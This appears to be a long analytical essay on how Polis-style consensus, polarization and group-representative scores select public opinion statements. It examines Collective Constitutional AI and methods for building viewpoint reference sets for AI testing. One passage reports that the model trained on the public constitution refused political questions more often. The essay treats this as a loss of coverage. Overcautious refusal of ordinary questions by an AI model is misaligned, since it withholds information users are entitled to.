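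Every group has the same weight, so a vote has more effect in a small group. If one more member of C agreed with S1, S1's score would rise from 0.576 to 0.648. One more supporter in A would raise it only to 0.587.

#### The effect of the groups

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of opinion groups. If the software merged groups A and C into one group of 70, the park-and-ride statement would score 0.76 and move from fourth place to second, even though no votes had changed. Group C's objection would then barely affect the result.

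Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.8² = 0.64 with two groups but 0.8⁵ = 0.33 with five. The same threshold is therefore stricter in conversations with more groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) had two groups and an effective cut-off of 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group. With three groups, the same cut-off would require about 90%, and S5 would be the only car-charge statement to pass.

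*feat* (nicobao, 2025), a set of changes to the Red Dwarf package, corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group then scores 0.80 however many groups there are. The correction keeps statements in the same order within a conversation and makes scores easier to compare between conversations.

The same set of changes also penalizes disagreement by replacing each group's P(agree) with P(agree) × (1 − P(disagree)). Polis's own score treats a pass and a disagree vote alike, because both reduce the share who agree. If half a group agrees and the other half passes, the group contributes 0.5 to either score. If the other half disagrees, it contributes 0.5 to Polis's score but 0.25 to the new one. Penalizing disagreement more than passing makes sense for measuring consensus, since someone who passes has not objected.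 In the car-charge example nobody passes, so the change squares each group's figure and leaves the order the same.

#### Smoothing

Polis smooths each group's estimate in the same way as the shares in its routing formula:

P(agree | group) = (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

This has the same effect as giving every group one extra agree vote and one extra disagree vote. It stops a single vote from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%, but it also lowers high scores when a group is small. A statement that all 100 residents supported would score 0.87, mostly because group C has only ten members.

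Smoothing can also produce odd results at the bottom of the ranking. A statement with no votes gets 0.5 in each group, or 0.125 overall, which is higher than the smoothed scores for S2, S3, S4 and S7 (0.022 to 0.059). Among S2, S4 and S7, S4 has the highest unsmoothed score but the lowest smoothed one. Small differences between low scores therefore mean little, and a middling score may only show that hardly anyone voted.

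### Minimum agreement

minimum agreement = the lowest P(agree | segment)

The segments can be opinion groups or categories that the organisers chose in advance, such as political parties. The figure of at least 84% agreement on every side in the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding project is such a minimum. A minimum is easier to interpret than a product, and it doesn't automatically fall when there are more groups.

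However, the minimum depends only on the least favourable segment. S4 has a minimum of 0.10 because of group B, and that would not change even if everyone in group A came to support banning cars. The minimum also often comes from a small segment, where one vote can change the result a lot. If true support is 80% in each of ten segments and ten people from each segment vote, there is a 72% chance that at least one segment will show support of 60% or less.

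### Bridging

Group-informed consensus and minimum agreement are both ways to find bridging statements, which get support from people who otherwise disagree. Community Notes places people on a continuous scale instead of in groups, and favours notes that people at different points on the scale find helpful. Ovadya and Thorburn's general 2023 account of bridging covers social media ranking and governance as well as opinion mapping. Gelauff notes that it presents Polis as the version of bridging with discrete groups.

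A high score is evidence of bridging only if the groups disagree about other things. If Polis split 100 like-minded people into three groups at random, a statement with 86% support would score about 0.64, which is higher than S1's score, even though there would be no divide to bridge.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* raises a related concern about ranking online comments. Bridging between the political left and right could make moderate comments more visible while failing to represent people with other views. The proposal to ban cars illustrates the problem, since nine of the ten people in group C support it, but it has one of the lowest consensus scores and ties for the lowest minimum.

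### Division

A simple way to find divisive statements is the polarization index:

polarization index = 1 − |agree share − disagree share|

The index is 1 when equal numbers agree and disagree, and 0 when everyone votes the same way. For S7, it is 1 − |0.55 − 0.45| = 0.90. A low index can mean that a large majority agreed with a statement or that a large majority rejected it. S5 has an index of 0.14, and a statement that 93% of people rejected would have the same index.

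Because the index uses only the totals, it can hide a small group's position. If everyone in group C supported a statement and everyone else opposed it, the index would be 0.20, lower than the figure for more buses, so the question would look settled.

The index can also be high when opinion groups do not differ. If half of each group agreed with a statement and half disagreed, the index would be 1, even though every group had voted the same way. The index can also be high when most people pass. If 10% agree, 10% disagree and 80% pass, it is again 1. Anyone who uses the index should therefore also report the share of passes and the results for each group.

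### Group-representative statements

To find what distinguishes a group, Polis compares it with all the other participants:

ratio = P(agree | group) ÷ P(agree | everyone else)

In group A, 51 of 60 people agree with S2, compared with 5 of the 40 people outside it. The ratio of these agreement rates is 0.85 ÷ 0.125 = 6.8. S3 has the highest ratio for group B and S4 the highest for group C. Popular statements like S5 have ratios close to 1 because people outside the group agree with them too.

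This is a ratio of probabilities, although Small and colleagues call it an odds ratio. The odds ratio for S2 would be about 40, so the two are not interchangeable.

The ratio can be very high even for a statement that most of the group rejects. If three of the ten people in group C agreed with a statement and one of the other 90 people did, the ratio would be 27. Polis therefore combines the ratio with other measures, including a significance test.

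#### The significance test

The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* describes the test as basically Fisher's exact test. According to jucor (2026), in *Fix D6*, a proposed change to the Polis code, the software in fact uses a two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes inside and outside the group, p₁ and p₂ are the shares that agree, and p is the share for both together. The software first adds 1 to all four counts of agrees and votes, which makes extreme results less likely in small groups. A second test checks whether agreement within the group is above 50%:

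z = 2√(n + 1) × [(agrees + 1) ÷ (n + 1) − 0.5]

where n is the number of votes in the group. The final score, which jucor (2026), in *Fix D7*, gives from the original code, multiplies everything together:

final score = ratio × z against everyone else × P(agree | group) × z against 50%

The ratio and P(agree | group) are the smoothed versions. The table applies the calculation to the car-charge statements.

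| Statement and group | Smoothed ratio | z against everyone else | z against 50% | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 for A | 5.9 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 191 |
| S7 for A | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 94 |
| S3 for B | 4.5 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 118 |
| S4 for C | 4.8 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 57 |

S4 has a higher ratio than S3 but half the final score, because group C is so small. This doesn't lower its rank, since Polis ranks statements separately for each group. But it is harder for a statement to pass the tests in a small group. The software treats a z above about 1.28 as significant, so to pass the second test, a statement needs the support of 7 out of 10 people in group C (70%), but only 35 out of 60 in group A (58%).

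The statement that three members of C supported would fail because its z-score against 50% is negative, so it would not appear among Polis's group-representative statements. A tester might still want to include it as a viewpoint, since four people hold it.

Polis runs the same calculation for disagreement and uses the results when a group has no representative statement that it agrees with. Statements that a group rejects are harder to turn into viewpoints. Group B might have rejected S2 because it thinks the city should never introduce the charge, or only because it thinks a year is too soon.

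#### Differences between programs

The newer Python version of the Polis engine added the two test results instead of multiplying them. With the figures above, adding gives S5 a score of 7.5 for group A, close to the 8.5 for S7, even though 90% of everyone else also wants the revenue published. Multiplying gives 6.6 for S5 and 94 for S7. The Python formula for disagreement was worse, because it could give high scores to statements that few people in the group disagreed with. jucor proposed a correction in March 2026.

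Red Dwarf had a different error: it used data on disagreement to choose the statements that a group agreed with. nicobao fixed this and also objected to Polis's limit of five representative statements per group, which applies whether a conversation has ten statements or a thousand. Red Dwarf's alternative ranks all the statements and marks as many as the evidence supports, while limiting the expected share of false positives.

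On one dataset with three groups, this method chose four, zero and eight statements for the respective groups, while Polis chose five, one and five. The group with no statements may still have distinctive views, but its votes did not differ clearly enough from those of the other groups. A tester should therefore recalculate the scores along with the groups and keep the full ranking.

### Whether separate agreements amount to consensus

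All these scores treat statements one at a time. Connor questions whether the result should be called "consensus", starting from the experience of Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. He told Connor that when his association tried Polis once, it identified consensus among statements that had no substantive connection with each other. In his view, people can reach consensus only by talking in person.

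Connor argues more broadly that Polis's makers have changed the meaning of "consensus". In the tradition of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people create consensus through discussion, whereas Polis's makers treat it as something that already exists in people's opinions and that software can reveal. Connor warns of "illusions of consensus", in which political conflict is hidden and a group appears to agree without having settled anything it could act on.

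Connor found no other public complaint like de la Rive Box's, and nobody at the Computational Democracy Project responded to requests for contact. The article describes consensus statements as those with the most agree votes in each opinion group. The score actually multiplies agreement across groups, but correcting the description doesn't answer the objection.

The makers can reply that their claim is more modest. The Computational Democracy Project says one of Polis's goals is to find "common ground or rough consensus". Small and colleagues say that the method assumes no relationship between statements, except that people can compare them, and that its results should feed into later processes. On this view, knowing that 93 of 100 residents want the revenue published is useful, whether or not that has anything to do with buses. People can then discuss how the statements fit together, as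 ministries, Uber and taxi firms did in Taiwan.

This is a good defence of the score for a single statement, but not of combining several high-scoring statements into a plan. S1, S5 and S6 have the support of 86%, 93% and 85% of residents, yet as few as 64 of the 100 may support all three. In group C, as few as four out of ten may do so. Finding the actual number requires votes from people who saw all three statements.

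The three statements also don't address whether the city should introduce the charge. Someone who opposes it can still want the city to publish the revenue and exempt disabled people if the charge goes ahead. Reporting a consensus among the residents on the car charge would therefore be wrong.

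## What Collective Constitutional AI kept and left out

Collective Constitutional AI, the alignment assembly that Anthropic and CIP held in 2023, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. The organisers kept the statements with the highest group-informed consensus. Huang and colleagues published the seed statements, the final rules and examples of the statements left out, so the experiment is a good case for studying how selection by consensus affects a range of opinion.

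Constitutional AI trains a model using a written list of principles, called a constitution. A grader model selects which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and the model in training learns to respond more like the selected one.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. To take part, people had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screening had produced confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the screening would cause little bias, because 58% of Americans already knew of ChatGPT. But people can easily know of ChatGPT without reading and talking about AI, so the panel probably lacked people who ignore the subject or avoid it on purpose.

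The organisers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution for Claude. They also changed Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could write their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. It also meant that participants read other statements before writing, whereas Remesh participants write first.

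| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Statements submitted | 1,127 |
| Statements left after moderation | 275 |
| Distinct ideas kept by group-informed consensus | 95 |
| Principles in the constitution | 75 |

Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person according to the organisers. That average implies about 1,125 people rather than 1,002, so the total probably includes votes from people whom the organisers later removed as invalid. Huang and colleagues report two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people, which also add up to more than 1,002 because these figures come from the uncleaned data.

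CIP moderated the statements alone and removed about three quarters of them, compared with 30% in the median open-ended conversation in Gelauff's collection. Many of the rejected statements were duplicates or nonsense. CIP reworded some statements instead of rejecting them. For instance, it turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

Other rejected statements expressed real opinions that a constitution could not put into practice. One was that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot had no means of doing in 2023. Huang and colleagues mention another that would have kept people with a criminal record from using AI. A tester who asks a model whether AI should report crimes, or who should have access to it, would want both statements. The reason for removing the first is also weaker now, because many models can send messages and operate other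 software.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas in 58 principles, and the organisers wanted a public constitution of similar length so that the training method would work on it. They split the public statements into separate ideas and kept the top 95 by group-informed consensus. The cut-off was 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70, so more than half of the statements scored below it.

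Three people then merged similar statements into principles, and nobody voted on the merged wording. Three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle, and ten about objectivity became four. One of those ten was a request for balanced information on "both sides of the political spectrum". The statement was merged into a principle about "all sides of a situation", which is a broader requirement when an issue has more than two sides.

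Huang and colleagues removed duplicate statements, partly because participants might not have repeated an idea if Polis had shown them the earlier version. They were not sure this was the right choice, since keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better.

Finally, Collective Constitutional AI reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This turned some absolute rules into matters of degree. One seed statement was that the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident, but the matching principle only calls for choosing the response that is less likely to provide information without that confidence.

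### What fell below the threshold

Huang and colleagues give four examples of statements that failed because few people agreed with them: that AI should have emotion, should not give advice, should be an ordained minister, and should not learn the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The minister statement may have been a joke, but the diversity statement expresses one side of a long-running American political argument. A response about how companies should train AI could well need to include that view.

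Two more example statements failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues call them public statements, but both match, word for word, seed statements that the organisers wrote. Without those seeds, this disagreement might not have appeared in the data.

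The organisers had marked eight of the 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, and none of the eight made it into the constitution. The closest match to any of them is a principle against expanding on conspiracy theories. The missing seeds include ones about protecting free speech, respecting non-Western perspectives, putting marginalised communities first and acting in support of democracy. Nine of the 13 unmarked seeds reappear, either nearly unchanged or merged with similar statements.

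Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have materially changed the final output. They may be right about the constitution, since participants could have come up with the same nine ideas themselves. But a tester looking for disagreement would find much of it in the eight controversial seeds.

### How much the public agrees

The median polarization index was low, at 0.25. Huang and colleagues concluded from this and the consensus scores that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave. They added that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides".

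The agreement is real, but much of it concerns statements that are hard to oppose. The full list, in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, includes instructions for the grader to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most acceptable" or is "most worthwhile". Other principles sound more specific but leave room for disagreement about how to apply them. Two people could both support choosing the response that "least promotes extreme beliefs" and still disagree about whether a ban on all private guns is an extreme belief.

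Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it, and they suggest asking participants to judge a model's behaviour in particular cases. The scores might have been much lower if they had done this in 2023.

The medians also give extra weight to ideas that appear in many statements. The 275 statements include 13 about honesty and accuracy and ten about objectivity, and each counts separately. If participants had written one statement about honesty and 13 about free speech, the median could have been quite different with no change in anyone's opinions.

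Even a typical score can hide a sizeable gap between the groups. Suppose 95% of group A and 73% of group B agree with a statement and everyone else disagrees. Given the published group sizes, the statement's polarization index is 0.25 and its consensus score is 0.69, both very close to the medians. The lowest consensus score, 0.04, could mean 20% support in both groups, or 80% in one and 5% in the other.

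The evidence does not fully support the comment about partisan divides. To protect privacy and avoid claiming to speak for particular groups, the organisers did not balance the panel by party or break down the results by demographic group. Their analysis therefore cannot show whether Democrats and Republicans agreed. The votes support the narrower conclusion that Americans who follow AI news mostly agree on broadly worded rules for an honest, polite and fair chatbot.

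### How the trained model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models scored about equally on tests of language and mathematics. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The public model was less biased in all nine BBQ categories, which include age, religion and disability.

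The public model did worse on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model refused to answer more often, probably as a result of the principles about being impartial.

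The same caution might also have helped on BBQ, where a model that declines to guess avoids the stereotype. If so, the two results partly share a cause, but the published scores aren't enough to tell whether they do.

The results were different for questions with a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the other model declined to give a view. For the public model, objectivity seems to have meant stating the evidence on factual questions and staying out of political ones.

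For a tester interested in viewpoints, the refusals matter more than the lost points. OpinionQA measures how closely a model's choices match those of a population, so it cannot show whether a longer answer would set out the range of opinion. But a refusal that mentions no views has zero coverage. Under the public constitution, the model should give information that reflects all sides, yet training on it seems to have produced more refusals on political questions. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts for both models. They later thought this was probably a mistake, because some public principles had little to do with those prompts.

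### What suits a constitution and what suits a reference set

Selecting statements by consensus is easier to defend for a constitution, because a model has to act on its principles and people who reject one still have to live with the result. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes judging AI constitutions partly by whether a pluralistic community could reasonably accept them, whether their principles contradict each other, and whether a model can act on them. By these standards, it makes sense to leave out both statements about liberty and the common good.

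The process required more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. A statement supported by 95% of group A and half of group B would have failed, even with about 79% of all participants in favour. A minority could therefore block a principle from the constitution, but could not add one without the majority's support.

That protects people from rules they oppose, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to know what those people think. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that selecting opinions for consensus can hide conflicts and leave out minority views. A reference set doesn't have to be coherent, because nobody has to follow it, and a list of views on a disputed question should contain contradictions.

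| Type of statement | In a constitution | In a reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Two that contradict each other, such as liberty first and the common good first | Leave both out, or add a rule for choosing between them | Keep both |
| One that a small minority supports | Usually leave out | Keep if it meets the minimum level of support, and record that level |
| One that the model cannot carry out, such as who may use AI | Leave out | Keep if it answers the test question |
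| One that almost everyone accepts, such as being honest | Keep | Keep only if it answers the test question |
| One too vague to apply, such as having good qualities | Rewrite or leave out | Leave out |

Vague statements are a weakness in either document. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, but specific ones steered the details of its behaviour better. Selection by consensus works against specific statements, because each added detail gives somebody a reason to disagree. The organisers of a future constitution might therefore do better to ask for specific rules and accept a lower threshold of agreement.

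### Public input at Anthropic since 2023

The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic continued to write Claude's constitution itself. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, however, the company reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). It credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond" and several Claude models. Gilad Abiri objects in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the document does not mention the 2023 experiment or use any of its lessons. The second claim is harder to establish, because a company can use an idea without crediting it. But the public did not vote on the text, and Abiri is right that explaining a decision openly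 does not make it democratic.

Anthropic also collected opinions on a much larger scale for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. An AI interviewer talked to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. The company says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses that team's research to change Claude's behaviour and design new evaluations. The interviews covered far more countries than the Polis panel, but everyone interviewed already used Claude, and they answered questions about their own lives instead of choosing rules.

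Anthropic reports that hope and alarm about AI mostly existed side by side in the same person and did not divide people into camps. A lawyer in Israel, for example, used AI to review contracts and worried about losing the ability to read them without it. A reference set about AI at work should therefore list both positions, and a tester should not assume that different people hold them.

### Using the released data

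Huang and colleagues released the anonymised data from before and after cleaning, and their processing code. A tester should start from these files rather than the 75 principles, which leave out most of the disagreement.

The data suit questions about how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should produce offensive content when a user asks for it. The seed statement about free speech gives one position, and several participant statements against hate speech and toxicity give another. A tester could then look through the low-scoring and rejected statements for other positions, such as the view that the answer should depend on the user's age. The conversation did not cover gun control or taxes, so it is of no use for questions about them.

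The 275 approved statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each. Group B made up about 35% of participants, so it would have cast around 49 of those votes, enough for a rough estimate of its support. But statements that people disliked probably received fewer votes, because Polis was using its routing formula at the time.

Finding out who supports two statements at once is harder. If Polis had chosen the statements at random, fewer than 20 people would have voted on both in a typical pair. The number is probably higher for the two seed statements about liberty and the common good, since they were available from the start. A tester can count the people who agreed with both, and their agreement would suggest a third position that neither seed expresses.

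Any population shares from these votes describe Americans who followed AI news in 2023. They are too old and too narrow for weighted coverage today, so a tester who needs current shares should survey a new panel on the positions.

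## Choosing the statements: shared, divisive or representative of each group

Scores only rank statements. A tester still has to decide which ones go into the reference set, and a model gets credit only for views in that set.

The seven traffic statements contain three positions on the test question "Should the city charge people for driving in the centre?" Some residents want the charge (S2 and S7), some object that it punishes people who must drive (S3), and some would ban cars instead (S4). The other statements are requests for more buses (S1), published revenue (S5) and an exemption for disabled people (S6). A resident can agree with all three whatever they think of the charge.

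### Four lists from the same votes

Suppose the tester can use only three statements. The first three rules in the table each select three, and the last one selects statements without that limit.

| Rule | Statements chosen | Positions on the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Highest group-informed consensus | S5, S1, S6 | None |
| Highest polarization index | S7, S2, S3 | Support (twice) and opposition |
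| Most representative statement of each group | S2, S3, S4 | Support, opposition and the ban |
| Whole pool | All seven | All three, with support listed twice |

Suppose four models answer the question. The first response avoids it, saying that the city should run more buses, publish the revenue from any charge and exempt disabled people. The second says only that a charge is the fairest way to cut traffic and should start within a year. The third repeats this and adds the objection about people who must drive. The fourth includes all of that and also mentions the ban. The table shows each response's coverage.

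| Response | Consensus list | Polarization list | One per group | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the question | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/7 |
| Supports the charge | 0/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| Gives both sides | 0/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| Gives both sides and the ban | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 4/7 |

On the consensus list, the one response that takes no position gets full marks, while the response that presents all the positions gets zero. A model that has learned to avoid political arguments could score very well on such a list.

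The last two responses score the same on the polarization list because the list omits the ban. The one-sided response also gets two thirds of the marks on that list for making the same point twice. With the whole pool, the response that avoids the question scores the same as the one that gives both sides.

The group rule works best here, but the example is favorable to it because the three groups happen to match the three positions. Real opinion groups often won't match positions this way.

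### Why a consensus list leaves out views that count

The case against using consensus scores to build a reference set can be written as a short argument:

1. A viewpoint belongs in the reference set if a significant part of the population holds it.
2. Group-informed consensus gives a statement a score near zero if almost everyone in one opinion group rejects it, however many people support it elsewhere.
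3. On a disputed question, significant parts of the population hold views that another group rejects.
4. A list of the statements with the highest consensus scores therefore leaves out viewpoints that belong in the reference set.

Premise 1 follows from Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer. Wu and Bodhwani likewise distinguish representing the range of views that people support from finding one broadly acceptable response. A view can be reasonable even if an entire group rejects it, because groups usually reject each other's views. In the example, 90% of group B rejects starting the charge within a year, and 85% of group A rejects the claim that the charge punishes people who must drive. Excluding every view that some group rejects would remove both sides of the argument.

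Premise 2 follows from how the score is calculated. The score multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so it can never be higher than the lowest of them. For example, if 95% of one group and 5% of another group of equal size agree with a statement, half of all participants support it, but it scores only about 0.05. A statement that only 30% of each group supports would score higher, at 0.09.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim and can be false. If the groups agree about the test question, selecting statements by consensus loses little. The groups in Collective Constitutional AI agreed on much, but the cut-off still removed the opposing statements about individual liberty and the common good.

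The conclusion also assumes that the list is fairly short, because a tester who keeps going down the consensus ranking will eventually reach every statement. In the car-charge example, though, the four statements that take a position rank last, and the list must include the top six of the seven statements to cover all three positions.

### What consensus lists do well

Anyone can submit a statement, so a pool will contain jokes, mistakes and opinions that only the author holds. Consensus scores screen these out, because a statement can't score well without support. A minimum level of support would also screen them out, while discarding fewer minority views. For example, requiring at least 5% of voters to agree would remove the jokes but keep the ban on cars, which 24 of the 100 residents support.

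Consensus lists are also hard for a faction to take over. Even if activists vote for their own statement in large numbers, it won't reach the top unless other groups like it too. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) simulated a poll without this protection, in which each voter sees a short selection of other people's arguments. When a coordinated group flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason, the share of available reasons in a typical selection fell from 0.81 to 0.34. It fell only to 0.44 when the selection rule took the number of authors into account. The figures don't transfer to Polis, because the voters were simulated and the selection rule was different, but someone could flood a whole-pool list in the same way.

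The protection works in only one direction, because a small faction can still greatly lower a statement's score. Eight of the ten people in group C want more buses. If five of those eight voted against the statement instead, its consensus score would fall from 0.576 to 0.216, even though 81 of the 100 residents would still support it.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2026) argue that "common ground" is not well defined for voting rules, and propose a definition based on proportional veto, in which a group's power to block statements depends on its size. Roughly, a tenth of the participants could block only the tenth of possible statements they like least. That would be a fairer way to decide what counts as shared, since Polis gives group C as much power over every score as group A, which is six times as large. It would still favour statements that everyone can accept, so it wouldn't supply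 the opposing positions.

Selecting statements group by group lacks the consensus list's resistance to factions, because any faction big enough to form its own opinion group will get a statement on the list. That is the right result when the faction's members are real people with a real opinion. The remedy for fake accounts is to check who takes part, for instance by using a recruited panel.

The best reason to keep consensus statements is that they contain points a two-sided answer leaves out. A response could give the arguments for the charge, against it and for a ban, but never mention that most people in every group want to exempt disabled people, which a resident who asked the question would probably want to know.

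A shared concern can also define a separate position. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of Overton pluralism, one of three positions on expanding car-free streets is to expand them with exemptions. Some residents may likewise support the charge only if disabled people are exempt. Someone who opposes the charge altogether can also vote for the exemption, so the tester has to check who agreed with both S6 and S2.

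All this is a case for keeping the shared statements somewhere. They shouldn't take places that disputed positions need.

### Divisive statements

A list of divisive statements at least starts with what people disagree about. The polarization index also needs no opinion groups, so it can detect disagreements that the groups hide. This method can go wrong in three ways.

Some divisive statements are slogans. "Drivers have ruined this city" might split residents evenly, but it doesn't propose anything, and a model shouldn't have to repeat it to get full marks. The tester can still use the votes to see what else the slogan's supporters agreed with, and choose a plainer statement from those. If there isn't one, the slogan may show only that some people are angry.

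Other statements divide people because the wording is ambiguous. One resident may read "People should pay their fair share for the roads" as support for the charge, and another as a complaint that drivers already pay fuel tax. Two warning signs are a large share of passes and an even split in every group that is unrelated to how people voted on other statements. Neither sign proves that the wording is at fault, because a real disagreement can cut across the groups, as the gun buyback did in the six-person example. The tester can use these signs to choose which statements to reread, and then judge whether the wording is ambiguous.

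The index also misses small groups' positions, such as the ban on cars (S4). A better measure of division is the largest gap in agreement between any two groups. The gap is 0.80 for the ban, 0.75 for both S2 and S3, and 0.70 for S7, and no other statement has a gap above 0.20. The top three would then be S4, S2 and S3, which the group rule also picks. However, this measure depends on the groups being identified correctly.

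### One statement per group

One statement per group is enough in the car-charge example, but that limit is too strict for real data. Most of the conversations that Gelauff examined had only two groups, so most lists would have only two statements, and a complicated argument would look like a debate between two camps.

A group's most representative statement may also be irrelevant to the test question. If the statement that best separated group B from everyone else were "I live outside the city", the list would contain no objection to the charge. The tester has to set aside such statements first, and then choose as many as it takes to represent each group.

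Even then, the way the software groups residents can hide a position. Group A has 12 members who would ban cars and group C has only nine, but the ban gets onto the list because nearly everyone in group C supports it. If the software had merged the two groups, 21 of the 70 members (30%) would have supported the ban. That is too few for it to count as representative of the merged group, so the list would have left out a position that almost a quarter of the residents support.

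### Justified representation

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers a way to protect minorities that doesn't depend on the groups the software identifies. Halpern and colleagues treat choosing statements as electing a committee, where the statements are the candidates and agreeing with a statement is a vote for it. Choosing the most popular statements can leave a minority unrepresented. In their example, 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% agree with another, and all the chosen statements come from the first set.

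Justified representation rules this out. If at least 1/k of the participants agree with the same statement, a list of k statements must include at least one that at least one of them agrees with. This applies wherever those participants fall on the opinion map and however they vote on other statements.

Suppose nine residents vote on five statements, and the list has three places.

| Statement | Five residents | Three residents | One resident |
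|---|---|---|---|
| Start the charge within a year | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| A charge is the fairest way to cut traffic | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Charge large cars more | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| The charge punishes people who must drive | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Ban cars instead | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

The most popular statements are the three in favour of the charge, with five votes each. If the list contained only those three, four residents would agree with nothing on it. The list would also break the guarantee, because the three opponents are a large enough group (nine residents divided by three statements) and all agree with a statement, yet none of them agrees with anything on the list. The tester can fix this by replacing one of the popular statements with the one the opponents agree with.

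The resident who wants to ban cars has no such claim, because a group needs at least three people to have one. One statement for the charge and one against it are enough to meet the guarantee, so the last place can go to any statement.

How to fill that place depends on what the list is for. Proportional approval voting, the rule on which Halpern and colleagues based their adaptive method, gives a list one point for the first statement that a person agrees with, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third. A second statement in favour of the charge would add 5 × ½ = 2.5 points and the ban would add 1, so the rule selects the second statement for the charge. This is sensible for a committee, where a larger group should have more members, but in a reference set it repeats one position and leaves another out. A tester should instead choose the statement supported by the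 most people who don't yet agree with anything on the list, which here is the ban.

#### When agreement isn't enough

Applied to a whole conversation, this guarantee can be met by the consensus list in the car-charge example, even though that list contains no position on the charge. With 100 residents and three places, a group needs at least 34 people to make a claim. Since 93 residents want the city to publish the revenue, at most seven can lack a statement they agree with, which is too few to make a claim.

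People can agree with a statement that doesn't express their view. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Generative Social Choice* by treating each statement as a complete viewpoint and asking how well it captures what a person thinks. They say that letting several partial statements together represent someone would lead to "vague, inoffensive statements". Polis collects only agree, disagree and pass votes, so the tester has to remove statements that don't answer the test question before applying the guarantee.

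Balanced justified representation is a stronger guarantee than justified representation. If two out of three people agree with one pair of statements and the third agrees with another pair, a list with one statement from the first pair and both from the second satisfies justified representation, although it gives two thirds of the places to one third of the people. The balanced version prevents this by matching each person to one statement, with an equal number of people for each. This gives a fairer summary of a population, but it is less useful for a reference set in which every viewpoint counts the same, because the larger groups will tend to get several versions of their position.

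#### Tests on Remesh data

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, tested the basic guarantee, justified representation, on ten questions about campus protests from two Remesh sessions. For each question, they chose the eight answers with the highest minimum agreement among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. These bridging lists met the guarantee on only five of the ten questions and, on average, left 15% of participants without an answer they agreed with. Requiring the guarantee reduced that to 4% and lowered the bridging score by only about 6%, though in the worst case it could have cut the score to an eighth.

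The guarantee contributed less to the result than these figures suggest. One or two answers were always enough to satisfy it, so any answers could fill at least six of the eight places.

Hafid and colleagues compared a wider range of rules on six questions from the same Remesh data. Two questions were contested, meaning a random list of five answers left more than 20% of participants with nothing they agreed with. On those two, choosing the most popular answers was no better than choosing at random. Bridging left fewer people out but usually did worse than the rules based on justified representation, especially on short lists.

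They also tested a diversity rule, which is meant to choose a list so that every answer left out had much the same supporters as some answer on it. This rule usually covered the range of answers best, but it doesn't guarantee large groups a place. Justified representation has the opposite weakness, because it can ignore a new and very unpopular opinion, so a tester needs some statements chosen by each rule.

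Both studies relied on votes that Remesh had predicted. To check whether this affected their results, Hafid and colleagues repeated their comparison on 174 sets of votes from groups of five people in Britain, in which everyone had voted on every statement. The advantages over choosing by popularity mostly held up. The researchers couldn't include bridging in this check because the public data left out people's politics. The evidence for justified representation over bridging therefore still depends on predicted votes.

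### What people thought of the results

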